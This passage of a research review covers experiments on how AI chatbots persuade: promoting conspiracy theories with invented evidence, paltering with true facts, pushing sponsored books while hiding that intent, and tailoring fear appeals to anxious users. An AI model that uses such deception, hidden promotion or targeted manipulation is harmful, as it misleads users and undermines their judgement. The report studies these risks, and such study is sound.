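| Told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

When the model was free to lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against, and said they had learned more from the arguments in favor. However, very large changes were more common with debunking, which moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

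Instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by almost two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from refusals. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was meant to promote a theory, the model did not do so. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, belief must have risen by nearly 8 points on average, about two-thirds of the ordinary model's effect.

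The loss of the remaining third suggests that falsehoods help a model argue for a false conclusion. This is a stronger test than the fabrication experiment in the *Science* study, because the share of false claims changed by 17 percentage points instead of 2.5. It is still imperfect, because the model may have complied mostly when a theory was easier to defend, and an instruction to be accurate may also make a model hedge.

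The two results are compatible if falsehoods matter most when few facts support the claim. A chatbot arguing for a new railway can cite plenty of real advantages, so an invented one adds little. Invented evidence would help more in arguing that the government controls people with aircraft trails, because few real facts support that claim.

Even so, a model can mislead people without making false claims. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the ordinary model still raised belief by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Fact-checking individual claims would not catch a model that, for example, describes a real government cover-up and leaves the listener to conclude that another one is likely.

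A fourth experiment used newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, with 41% of its claims false. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. The most persuasive of the three therefore had the lowest share of false claims. Three models that differ in many ways cannot establish a pattern, but this is another sign that more false claims do not guarantee more persuasion. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

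When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the promoted theories fell below where it had started. The promoted theories also had less effect on what people would say in public. After a model argued against a theory, the share of people who said they would post in support of it fell by 23.9 points. After a model argued for one, the share rose by less than 9 points, even with Claude and Grok, and chance could explain the increase. People may be willing to consider a strange idea privately but worry about how posting it would make them look.

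### Putting an option first and arguing for it

When someone asks a chatbot what to buy, it often chooses the products, puts them in order and describes them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* separates the effect of the order from the effect of the description. In its experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. They used either a search page or a chatbot powered by one of five leading models.

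The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books shown to each person and labelled them as sponsored. Because the labels were random, someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, whatever their taste. A higher rate reflects the promotion.

The last column of the table gives the average detection score. A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

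| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

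Position alone had little effect. Putting a sponsored book first in the chatbot's list raised its share of choices to about seven percentage points above chance, and the result for the search page was not clearly different from chance. The difference between the chatbot and the search page could also be due to chance, so a conversation does not seem to make people much more likely to choose the first book listed.

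Telling the model to argue for the sponsored books added another 34.4 points. The sponsored book still came first, so the increase came from what the model wrote. All five models produced similar results.

Much of that writing was about the unsponsored books. In the study's statistical model, a conversation was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice if the chatbot cast doubt on every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than if it treated both alike. The difference was about 19 points if it gave only the unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions, and about 12 if it connected only the sponsored ones to the reader's tastes. These associations don't show that the tactics caused the choices. Superlatives and emotional praise showed no clear association, probably because the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, which left little variation to study.

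The models promoted sponsored books mostly through emphasis, as with paltering, and rarely through false claims. Claims that contradicted the catalogue in a book's favour were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. A customer who checked every statement about a book still couldn't tell that the chatbot would have described another one just as favourably if someone had paid for it.

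These effects are not comparable with the much smaller ones, about ten points, that chatbots typically achieve in politics. People choosing between unfamiliar novels often have no strong preference, and a poor choice matters little. They are likely to defend their views on immigration or taxes more firmly. The experiment shows how much a chatbot can steer people who have asked it to help them choose.

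### Hiding the intent

None of the chatbots disclosed its purpose unless the researchers had added the warning and labels. These raised the detection score but reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to almost no effect, so labels may help more than this result suggests. The comparison is also between two groups recruited several weeks apart. But more than half of the people who had a clear warning still chose a sponsored book, far above the 20% expected by chance.

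Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced sponsored choices by about a third. To seem impartial, the models had to give up much of what made them persuasive. The difference in length between descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books fell from 67 words to 29. The models also tailored their descriptions of sponsored books less to the reader, and largely stopped giving unsponsored books minimal descriptions. Adjusting for such differences in strategy and language shrank the gap in sponsored choices between the open and concealed sales pitches from 20.5 points to 1.7.

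Concealment therefore made the pitch less persuasive, but also harder to notice. When the model hid its promotion of the books, 14.6% of participants reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when it promoted them without trying to hide it. A company that wanted the most sales from a single visit would have no reason to use concealment, but one that feared complaints or lost customers might accept fewer sales so that fewer people noticed the bias.

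Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction. That may overstate the result, since most people in every condition preferred the dollar, but people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were no less attached to their choice than the others.

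The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three conditions with a persuasive chatbot, and did not clearly change among those who had used the search page. The book and its price were the same as before, but the chatbot participants had learned how it had influenced them, and some minded enough to give up the book.

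More objectionable features are therefore not necessarily more persuasive. Guilt and fear weaken a person's judgement even when they don't change the person's opinion, while an accurate list of facts can change many opinions without weakening anyone's judgement. Training a model to stop shaming its users would reduce process harm, but it probably wouldn't make the model much less persuasive.

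## What happens to persuasion when features are combined?

A commercial chatbot may remember its users, praise them and supply them with facts in the same conversation. The few experiments that vary several features at once give little evidence that each feature multiplies the effect of the others. In the most direct test, the chatbot with neither of the features under study was the most persuasive on average. In another experiment, a chatbot that could draw on seven persuasive strategies did only slightly better than one with the best single strategy. Most of these experiments are too small to measure an interaction precisely or lack the comparison groups needed to do so.

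### Warmth and contextualisation

Yazan and colleagues varied warmth and contextualisation in a 2×2 design. Participants read about an imaginary city, Harborview, that was considering automatic flood barriers. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, participants gave their decision and confidence rating again.

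All four versions of the assistant used the same arguments. The contextualised ones added analogies from the participant's own life, and the warm ones added greetings, praise and emojis. In the table, a larger fall in confidence means the assistant was more persuasive, and the last column covers only people who initially approved the budget.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving the budget to rejecting it |
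|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not contextualised | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, contextualised | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, not contextualised | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, contextualised | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

The interaction formula gives 8.2 − 4.0 − 4.4 + 11.5 = 11.3 points. The study's main statistical model, which adjusts for participants' trust in the assistant, AI literacy, chatbot use and personality, gives almost the same answer. Warmth alone made the assistant 7.16 points less persuasive, contextualisation alone made it 7.06 points less persuasive, and the interaction was +11.25. The separate losses add up to about 14 points, but the assistant with both features lost only about 3:

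−7.16 − 7.06 + 11.25 = −2.97

In a second model, which leaves out trust, the estimated loss is 3.60 points, with an interval from a loss of 10.2 to a gain of 3.0. The warm, contextualised assistant may therefore have been as persuasive as the plain one, but there is no evidence that it was more persuasive.

Average effects alone would not have shown this pattern. Averaged over the two levels of the other feature, warmth reduced persuasion by 1.9 points and contextualisation reduced it by 1.7, and both reductions could be due to chance.

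The interaction does not establish that one feature offsets the loss caused by the other. Adding warmth to the contextualised assistant raised its effect by 4.0 points, and adding contextualisation to the warm one raised it by 4.1, but neither gain was statistically significant. Perhaps either feature is enough to make an assistant sound like a salesperson, and adding the second does no further harm. In that case, the assistant with both features would lose about 7 points, and the interaction would be about +7, well within its interval of 2.3 to 21.1.

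The study was also too small to detect effects of this size reliably. It had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 13 points or a separate effect of about 9.5 points, and each of the three estimates is below its threshold. If the true effects equal the estimates, an identical study would miss the interaction about one time in three and each separate effect more than four times in ten. Studies this likely to miss real effects also tend to overestimate the ones they detect, because an estimate has to be large to reach statistical significance. A larger study should replicate the result before anyone designs a chatbot around it.

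### Why two unhelpful features might work better together

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for the separate losses but tested none of them. Judging a flood budget calls for accuracy, and earlier research found that people who want to be accurate respond better to a cold but competent source than to a warm but incompetent one. Participants rated the plain assistant highest for honesty and lack of bias (5.09 out of 7, compared with 4.79 to 4.87 for the others), though the difference could be due to chance. Emojis may have looked unprofessional. The analogies were not about the budget itself, so they may have diluted the arguments.

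None of this explains why the two features together did less harm than their separate effects predict. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to the user's life seem more fitting from a friendly assistant than from a neutral one. Answer length cannot be the reason, because contextualisation lengthened answers equally whether or not the assistant was warm. Perceived warmth cannot explain the pattern by itself either. Participants gave the assistant with both features the highest average warmth rating, 5.46 out of 7, yet its average effect was about twice that of either assistant with one feature. A mismatch between tone and content is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not ask participants whether the answers seemed natural or whether the assistant seemed to be trying to influence them.

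The features had no detectable effect on decisions. The assistant does seem to have influenced people, since 57% of those who first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approval. A few points of confidence may not be enough to change a yes-or-no choice, and participants had nothing at stake in an imaginary city. Each group also had only 68 to 78 initial approvers, so two groups would have had to differ by about 16 percentage points for the gap to stand out from chance.

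### When personal details bear on the decision

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) ran a similar 2×2 experiment with a different result. They asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The AI defended a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, using the same company data and sequence of arguments for everyone. For half the participants, it matched its style to their personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. Independently of this, for half the participants it connected its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as age, income or household.

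Of the participants who heard arguments connected to their own lives, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The first group also moved further towards the AI's ranking, by an average of 1.48 places compared with 0.98. The distance between two rankings is the total number of places the stocks are out of position, which is at most 4 for three stocks. When the AI's style matched the participant's personality, 53.3% changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% otherwise, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

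Both experiments kept the arguments the same and changed how the AI related them to the user, but personal details helped only in the investment study. One likely reason is that a person's age and income matter when deciding how much investment risk to take, so the AI could use them to give someone a reason to prefer a particular stock. An analogy from cooking might help someone understand a flood barrier, but it gives them no reason to cut the budget. The AI in the investment study also stated its preferred ranking, whereas Yazan and colleagues' assistant never recommended a decision.

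Rahman and colleagues found no significant interaction between style and personal details. For changes of ranking, they estimated the interaction at 0.67, where 1 would mean that each feature multiplies the odds by the same amount with or without the other. The interval ran from 0.23 to 1.94, so the combined effect on the odds could be anywhere from about a quarter of what the separate effects imply to nearly double it. Participants also barely noticed the change in style. They rated how well the AI's manner suited them at 5.23 out of 7 when it matched their personality and 4.72 when it did not, so the experiment combined personal details with only a weak change in style.

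The two studies also differ in which outcomes were affected. In the flood experiment, the features changed a confidence rating but had no detectable effect on decisions. In the investment experiment, personal details changed people's rankings but not their ratings of how likely they were to invest. Those ratings shifted towards the AI's favourite by about 27 points on average, with or without personal details. Wei and colleagues describe a similar pattern in two studies of charitable giving, where a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations. A conclusion about how two features combine may therefore hold for one outcome but not another.

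### A persona and an opinion

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) varied two features in a larger sample of 1,000 people in the UK, who discussed a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with GPT-5. The researchers randomly gave the model an extraverted or introverted personality and told it to argue for or against the motion.

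Participants rated the extraverted model warmer than the other model (3.42 versus 3.03 out of 5), but both changed opinions by the same amount, about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Participants rated a model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed.

Part of that second result may be an artefact. People with strong opinions often give slightly milder answers when asked the same questions again, which looks like persuasion if the model disagreed with them. The experiment had no control group without a persuasive conversation, so it could not measure this drift.

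Eder and colleagues analysed personality and opinion in separate regressions, so their results do not show whether a sociable manner helps a model more when it disagrees with the user than when it agrees. This combination matters in practice because anyone trying to persuade opponents has to disagree with them about something.

### Every strategy in one prompt

The second experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* compared seven single strategies with a prompt that described all seven. The combined prompt increased petition signing by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy (helping people to plan) and 16.2 for the weakest (giving facts).

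The researchers conclude that a combined strategy outperforms any single approach, though they call its advantage over the best ones modest. Even "modest" may overstate it, because the combined prompt led by only 2.5 points. With about 1,000 participants per strategy, the difference between any two has a margin of error of around four points. The evidence that the combined prompt beats the facts prompt is much stronger.

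There are good reasons to expect only a small gain from combining strategies. Conversations averaged about five turns, so time spent on one strategy left less for the others. The strategies' effects may also overlap. Promising to sign a petition and planning when to sign it both bring a person close to a commitment, and each person can sign only once.

The experiment does not cleanly test whether the strategies' effects add up, because the model could use any of them or none. With the combined prompt, one participant's conversation might have centered on a plan and another's on an emotional story. The model may have done well because it chose a suitable strategy for each person, rather than because it used several on the same person.

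The design also lacks a group that talked with a persuasive chatbot given no particular strategy. Without that group, we can't tell even whether combined strategies strengthen or weaken each other's effects. Suppose the model had combined only planning with a series of growing commitments, which raised signing by 20.6 points on its own. The table shows what simple addition would predict for this combination under two invented baselines.

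| Invented effect of a plain persuasive chatbot | Extra from planning | Extra from commitments | Prediction for both | Observed effect of the combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 6.2 | 5.6 | 26.8 points | 23.7 points |
| 19 points | 2.2 | 1.6 | 22.8 points | 23.7 points |

With the lower baseline, the strategies seem to get in each other's way. With the higher one, they seem to strengthen each other slightly.

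Participants' reports give some evidence that the model actually combined strategies. They rated how strongly they had experienced the process each strategy was meant to produce, such as an emotional response or a sense of commitment. With the combined prompt, participants gave high ratings to nearly all of them. But they gave these ratings after deciding whether to sign the petition, and those who had just signed may have remembered the whole conversation as more moving.

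Combining strategies does not always help. In the *Science* study, the information prompt changed opinions more than a similar combined prompt did. Having many strategies to choose from may therefore help a model more in getting people to act than in changing their opinions, though the two studies also offered the model different strategies.

### Training, prompts and the best combination

Hackenburg and colleagues randomised enough settings in the *Science* study to look for interactions between them. They found none between imitation training and the reward model, but imitation training barely worked by itself, so this result is weak evidence about combining training methods in general.

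The benefit of the information prompt did depend on the model. The prompt increased the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o significantly more than that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It also increased the number of factual claims and reduced accuracy more in those two models. OpenAI's changes between the two versions of GPT-4o seem to have made the newer one respond more strongly to a request for evidence.

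This is the best-supported interaction in the research on AI persuasion, because it comes from a very large experiment and the researchers planned the tests for persuasion and number of claims in advance. But Chen and colleagues later found that the same information prompt made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so more persuasive models do not necessarily gain more from it.

The study also estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2.

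The researchers did not build a chatbot with all the best settings and assign people to it. They picked out the best combinations statistically:

1. They trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict opinion change from a conversation's settings.
2. They predicted the result of each conversation using a forest trained on other conversations, so that a lucky result could not influence its own prediction.
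3. They selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.
4. They calculated the persuasive effect that they had actually observed in those 500 conversations.

The 15.9-point figure was therefore measured in real conversations, but those 500 conversations may include several combinations of settings. It also provides little evidence about whether the settings interact, because the best combination would beat the average one even if each setting only added its own effect.

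Simple addition seems to explain most of the combined effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an average effect of 11.8 points. Adding the average gains from the information prompt (2.3), the reward model in that study (0.8) and personalisation (0.4) gives 15.3, close to the estimate of 15.9 for the combination. This rough sum counts some of the prompt's benefit twice, because the model's average already includes conversations with that prompt, but correcting for this would change the total only slightly.

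The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. In the selected conversations, the AI made an average of 22.1 factual claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. In the average conversation, it made 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about one to between six and seven. More of this increase came from the larger number of claims than from the lower accuracy. At a 16.0% error rate, 22 claims would still have included three or four inaccurate ones.

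### Comparing results across studies

Another way to study combinations is to compare experiments that used different ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* does this with seven studies, covering 17,422 people in total. It measures how persuasive AI was compared with humans, not AI's total effect. On average, there was no clear difference between the two, but results varied widely across studies.

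The researchers tested whether the model, the format (a conversation or a single message) and the subject explained this variation. None of the three had a significant effect by itself, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In this joint analysis, AI did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

The joint analysis estimates a separate contribution for each factor and adds them up. It contains no interaction terms, so its results are not evidence that model, format and subject interact. Even without an interaction, a factor can look unimportant alone and important in a joint analysis if it tends to occur alongside another factor that hides its effect.

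The 82% is also much less impressive than it sounds, because the joint analysis was almost certain to fit well. It has six adjustable numbers, and the seven studies provide only twelve results, which cover just seven different combinations of model, format and subject. The researchers warn of overfitting, which means that an analysis has matched the quirks of its data and may not predict new results.

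The effects of model, format and topic are also hard to separate. Every result for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 comes from single messages, and every result for Claude comes from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. In the joint analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 appear to have had a larger advantage over people than GPT-4 did, which would be surprising because larger models generally persuade better. Separating these effects would require an experiment that randomly assigns people among all the combinations.

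### Which combinations have researchers tested?

The table summarises the main tests, including two earlier tests of praise and agreement. "Strength" refers to the evidence on how the features combine, which can be weak even when the evidence on each feature alone is good.

| Combination | Source | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and contextualisation | Yazan and colleagues | Each reduces persuasion alone, but together they reduce it less than addition predicts | Weak to moderate: a randomised 2×2 test, but with low power |
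| Matching style and personal details | Rahman and colleagues | Personal details change rankings; no clear interaction | Weak: the interval is very wide |
| Imitation training and a reward model | Hackenburg and colleagues | No sign of an interaction | Weak: a large study, but imitation did little by itself |
| Information prompt and choice of model | Hackenburg and colleagues | The prompt helps some models much more than others | Strong for the models tested, but newer models differ |
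| Several strategies in one prompt | *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Slightly more signatures than the best single strategy | Weak: no plain persuasive chatbot for comparison |
| Praise and agreement | Sun and Wang | Together they make the chatbot seem less sincere | Weak for persuasion: the test concerned impressions |
| Warm style and endorsement of the user's actions | Cheng and colleagues | Endorsement may build less trust when the reply is warm | Weak: one reply about an imagined dispute |

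This list is missing several combinations that are common in everyday use. The most important is probably memory of the user combined with agreeableness. Memory makes some models more agreeable, but no published experiment seems to have switched the two on and off separately and measured how far people's opinions moved towards a fixed position.

Warmth and information density may also interact. Friendly language might keep people reading a long list of claims, or make them less likely to question a false one. It might also take up space the chatbot could have used for evidence. Researchers could test this by keeping the number and accuracy of the claims fixed and varying only the tone.

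It is also unclear whether personalisation helps more when a model has many facts to choose from. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised both the information prompt and personalisation, so researchers could use their public data to get a first answer. Every persuasive shopping chatbot in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* put a sponsored book at the top of the list. Researchers could test whether the top position makes a sales pitch more effective by adding a group that sees the same pitch for a book further down.

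The effects of combined features are harder to study over long periods. Kirk and colleagues varied relationship-seeking behaviour and personalisation over four weeks, but according to *Tailored to you* (2026), they measured attachment, wellbeing and how engaging people found the chatbot, not persuasion. No one has tested whether a companion chatbot that remembers its user gradually becomes better at changing that person's opinions.

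These experiments would need about 8,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an interaction of 3 points, assuming they used Yazan and colleagues' design and answers varied as much as they did in that study.

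## How does the risk depend on which features are present together?

El-Sayed and colleagues write that the exact risk of any mechanism probably depends on the combination of model features at work. This is an expectation rather than a finding, and they leave the study of particular combinations to later research. They rank the six mechanisms individually so that developers know which to tackle first.

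| Risk of process harm | Mechanism | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | It always works around a person's reasoning, for example by hiding the real goal |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Their main purpose is to bypass reasoning |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism | It can give the false impression that the model is human |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Friendly behaviour can imply feelings that the model does not have |
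| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | Every answer has to present options somehow, but some ways of doing so hide what matters most |
| Lower | Personalisation | It does not by itself weaken a person's judgement |

The ranking covers process harm because researchers can judge it without knowing who the user is, whereas the same advice may help one person and hurt another. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, since people are more likely to choose badly if a chatbot has weakened their judgement. They say the order is "not an exact science" and invite others to contest it.

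### Why personalisation ranks last

A chatbot trying to persuade people to travel by train might stress speed to someone in a hurry and low emissions to someone worried about the climate. Neither argument weakens anyone's judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that good reasoning sometimes even requires tailoring, such as when a chatbot gives someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work.

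A model can also use the same knowledge about a person to choose a manipulative tactic that will work on them. Someone prone to anxiety, for instance, may be easier to manipulate through fear. Personalisation that does little harm on its own can therefore make a harmful tactic more effective.

When a fear appeal and information about a user's anxiety cause harm together, a ranking of single mechanisms has to attribute the harm to one of them, and this ranking attributes it to the fear appeal. That is reasonable as a moral judgement but can mislead a developer who is deciding what to fix. If fear appeals fail with most people but work when the model has information that the user is anxious, withholding that information from the model could prevent much of the outcome harm.

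### Where would a chatbot full of facts rank?

The ranking doesn't measure how strongly each mechanism persuades, and it leaves out information density, which has some of the best evidence behind it. In the most persuasive conversations of the *Science* study, the AI made between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, even though a chatbot that argues from facts looks like a case of rational persuasion. Across 100,000 such conversations, that would be more than 600,000 inaccurate claims.

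It is unclear where this chatbot belongs in the ranking under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions. They describe deception as claiming that false things are true, which would put the chatbot at the top. But they note in a footnote that this is a simplification, and that some accounts distinguish a deliberate lie from an honest mistake. The chatbot's rating therefore depends on whether someone assesses its strategy, which would make it low risk, or the truth of its claims, which would make it high risk.

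A chatbot can also mislead people without any attempt to persuade them, by giving wrong information that a check for guilt, fear or flattery would miss. Researchers working for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, put voters' questions to seven chatbots before the US midterms of November 2026, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

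### Tailoring with accurate reasons

Suppose a chatbot recommends a pension fund because its charges are low and the user retires in five years, and both statements are true. The persuasive effect of this kind of tailoring has varied between experiments. Advance information about the user added very little in the *Science* study, while connecting arguments to investors' own lives made a clear difference in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

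The claim that this combination does little harm is an inference. Rahman and colleagues assigned their AI a ranking in advance, so the personal reasons it gave supported its conclusion but did not lead to it. A chatbot can pick true and relevant reasons to fit an answer it would have given anyway. If it leaves out a fact that would have changed the user's mind, such as a penalty for early withdrawal, the tailoring becomes cherry-picking. Whether the combination is safe therefore depends on whether the reasons are complete as well as accurate, and completeness is much harder to check.

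### Tailoring with fear appeals

El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of the anxious user, but they cite no experiment in which a chatbot with information about users' anxiety appealed to their fears. The closest studies had different results. Appeals to fear were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour in Akbulut and colleagues' conversations, while Sabour and colleagues' chatbots, instructed to consider each person's vulnerabilities, moved many people towards harmful choices. Neither study varied appeals to fear and information about the user separately.

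A tactic that backfires on average can still be dangerous if a chatbot can identify the people it works on. Suppose that appeals to fear move the most anxious tenth of users 8 points towards the chatbot's position and move everyone else 2 points away. The average effect is then −1 point, and an experimenter would report that fear backfires. But a chatbot that could identify the anxious tenth and use fear only on them would move each of them 8 points towards its position.

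A direct test would be hard to justify because it would involve showing frightening messages to anxious people. Helen King of Google DeepMind says the company is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs (King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). For now, the claim about anxious users is psychologically plausible but not directly tested. The process harm is more certain, because exaggerating a danger to pressure someone is manipulative even if they ignore it.

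### Persuasion training with dense, partly false claims

This combination is the best measured of the four, because the *Science* study recorded both how accurate the chatbots' claims were and how much people's opinions changed. Most of the loss of accuracy seems to come from the instruction to supply many facts, and little from the reward model.

It is less clear how many false beliefs people took away. The *Science* study measured support for policies, and people can become more supportive of a policy without believing, or even remembering, every statistic in its favour. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments come closer because they measured belief in claims that were mostly false. Together, these results make it likely that an information-dense, inaccurate model would mislead many people, but they are not enough to estimate how many.

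### Memory with agreement over many conversations

El-Sayed and colleagues worry that long interactions let a model persuade people in steps too small to notice. In one of their hypothetical cases, a mental health chatbot keeps validating a user's feeling that nobody understands them, until the user decides against seeking professional help. The chatbot can do this without lying or threatening. The ranking places agreement in the middle, under trust and rapport, and memory at the bottom, under personalisation, so the two together look fairly safe.

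Measurements show that remembering the user makes some models more agreeable, and that three weeks with an AI that agreed with them left people more inclined to seek its advice, though no more certain of their views. The claim that memory and agreement together shift opinions over months is an inference. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), the researcher Rafael Batista warns that voters who consult a chatbot may become more confident without having learned much.

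Whether small shifts in opinion add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by half a point. If nothing faded, a hundred conversations would move it by 50 points. If a tenth of the accumulated shift faded before each new conversation, the total would level off at 5 points (0.5 ÷ 0.1). The persuasive effect of a single conversation fades over months, but nobody has measured how quickly the effect fades in someone who talks with the same chatbot every day.

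### The user and the setting

The risk may also depend on the user. El-Sayed and colleagues list conditions that may make someone easier to influence, including youth, loneliness, some mental illnesses and a lack of knowledge about the subject. Several of their examples pair a kind of person with a particular feature. For instance, a promise of money may work better on someone with a low income, and fake expertise on a non-native speaker of the language. Most of this evidence comes from psychology and business research, and El-Sayed and colleagues assume that it also applies to text written by language models.

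The setting affects both how likely manipulation is to succeed and how much harm it can do. Political beliefs may be especially hard to change through manipulation, but the harm is greater if it succeeds. Medicine, law, finance and companionship are also sensitive. King concludes from Google DeepMind's experiments that success in one domain does not predict success in another, so a reassuring result for health supplements is little evidence of safety for investments.

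People also have to talk to the chatbot before it can persuade them. Experiments usually pay them to do so, which can hide one way that features combine. In the invented example below, a campaign texts 100,000 people.

| Invented chatbot | People who talk with it | Share of them who change their minds | People who change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| More engaging | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
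| More informative | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Both | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

Each feature alone persuades another 50 people, but the two together persuade another 150. An experiment that paid everyone to talk would have found no effect from the engaging manner and no interaction. Outside the laboratory, warmth or agreement could therefore make a fact-heavy chatbot much more influential without making any single conversation more persuasive. This is still a hypothesis, but people's preference for agreeable chatbots is some reason to take it seriously.

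### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

Several US campaigns used a combination of this kind in 2026, when they had chatbots text with voters. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trained its chatbots to listen first, as in deep canvassing. Its partner Marty Santalucia told CBS News that they can also relate a voter's personal experiences to the candidate or cause (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Another company, Convos, limits its chatbots to material the campaign supplies and scores each voter's support from 0 to 100, so staff know whom to contact again. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that some companies train their bots to sound like the candidate.

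These systems combine rapport, personalisation and a one-sided choice of facts, which may not be the most persuasive combination. In the *Science* study, deep canvassing was less persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade, and short text messages leave little room for dense information. Limiting a chatbot to approved material may prevent some invented claims, but it also means that voters get only the information the campaign wants them to have.

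Few voters took part. Santalucia said Vector's more than 3 million messages had led to over 35,000 conversations, a rate of a little over 1%. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 messages and had exchanges with about 400 people, or 1.7%. In July, Santalucia had told NPR that the response rate was 5 to 10%, but that figure probably includes people who replied once and stopped. All these figures come from a firm or campaign with a reason to make the method look good.

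According to Santalucia, 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour, though an hour of texting may include long gaps. One woman told a chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, a story she said she had never shared with anyone. Her case shows that a chatbot can gain someone's trust, but not that it can win their vote.

No published study seems to have measured the effect of these conversations on votes. CBS News compares them with an experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale when it discussed policy, and a chatbot for Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him. Those participants had agreed to join a study, whereas people who answer a campaign's text may already like the candidate or just want to argue.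 Even if 3 in every 100 of Vector's conversations had changed a vote, the total would be about 1,000 votes spread over many races. The chatbots may matter more for deciding whom human volunteers should call.

Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, but strategists interviewed for NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) doubted that the ads had made much difference. This is professional opinion about one-way messages, so it is little help in judging conversations with AI models.

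### Three ways to reduce the risk

The simplest approach is to limit one feature at a time. Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, as Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in its first message. These rules are easy to state and check, and they remove a deception that has no good justification. They do much less to reduce persuasion, because chatbots have changed many opinions in experiments even when participants knew they were talking to an AI.

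Other limits would have a larger effect but would also make the AI less useful. Limiting an AI to human speed and response length removed its advantage over expert debaters, but would also make it worse at explaining a medical diagnosis. Instructing the AI to be accurate is more attractive, because it made the AI much less persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories and barely changed how persuasive it was when arguing against them.

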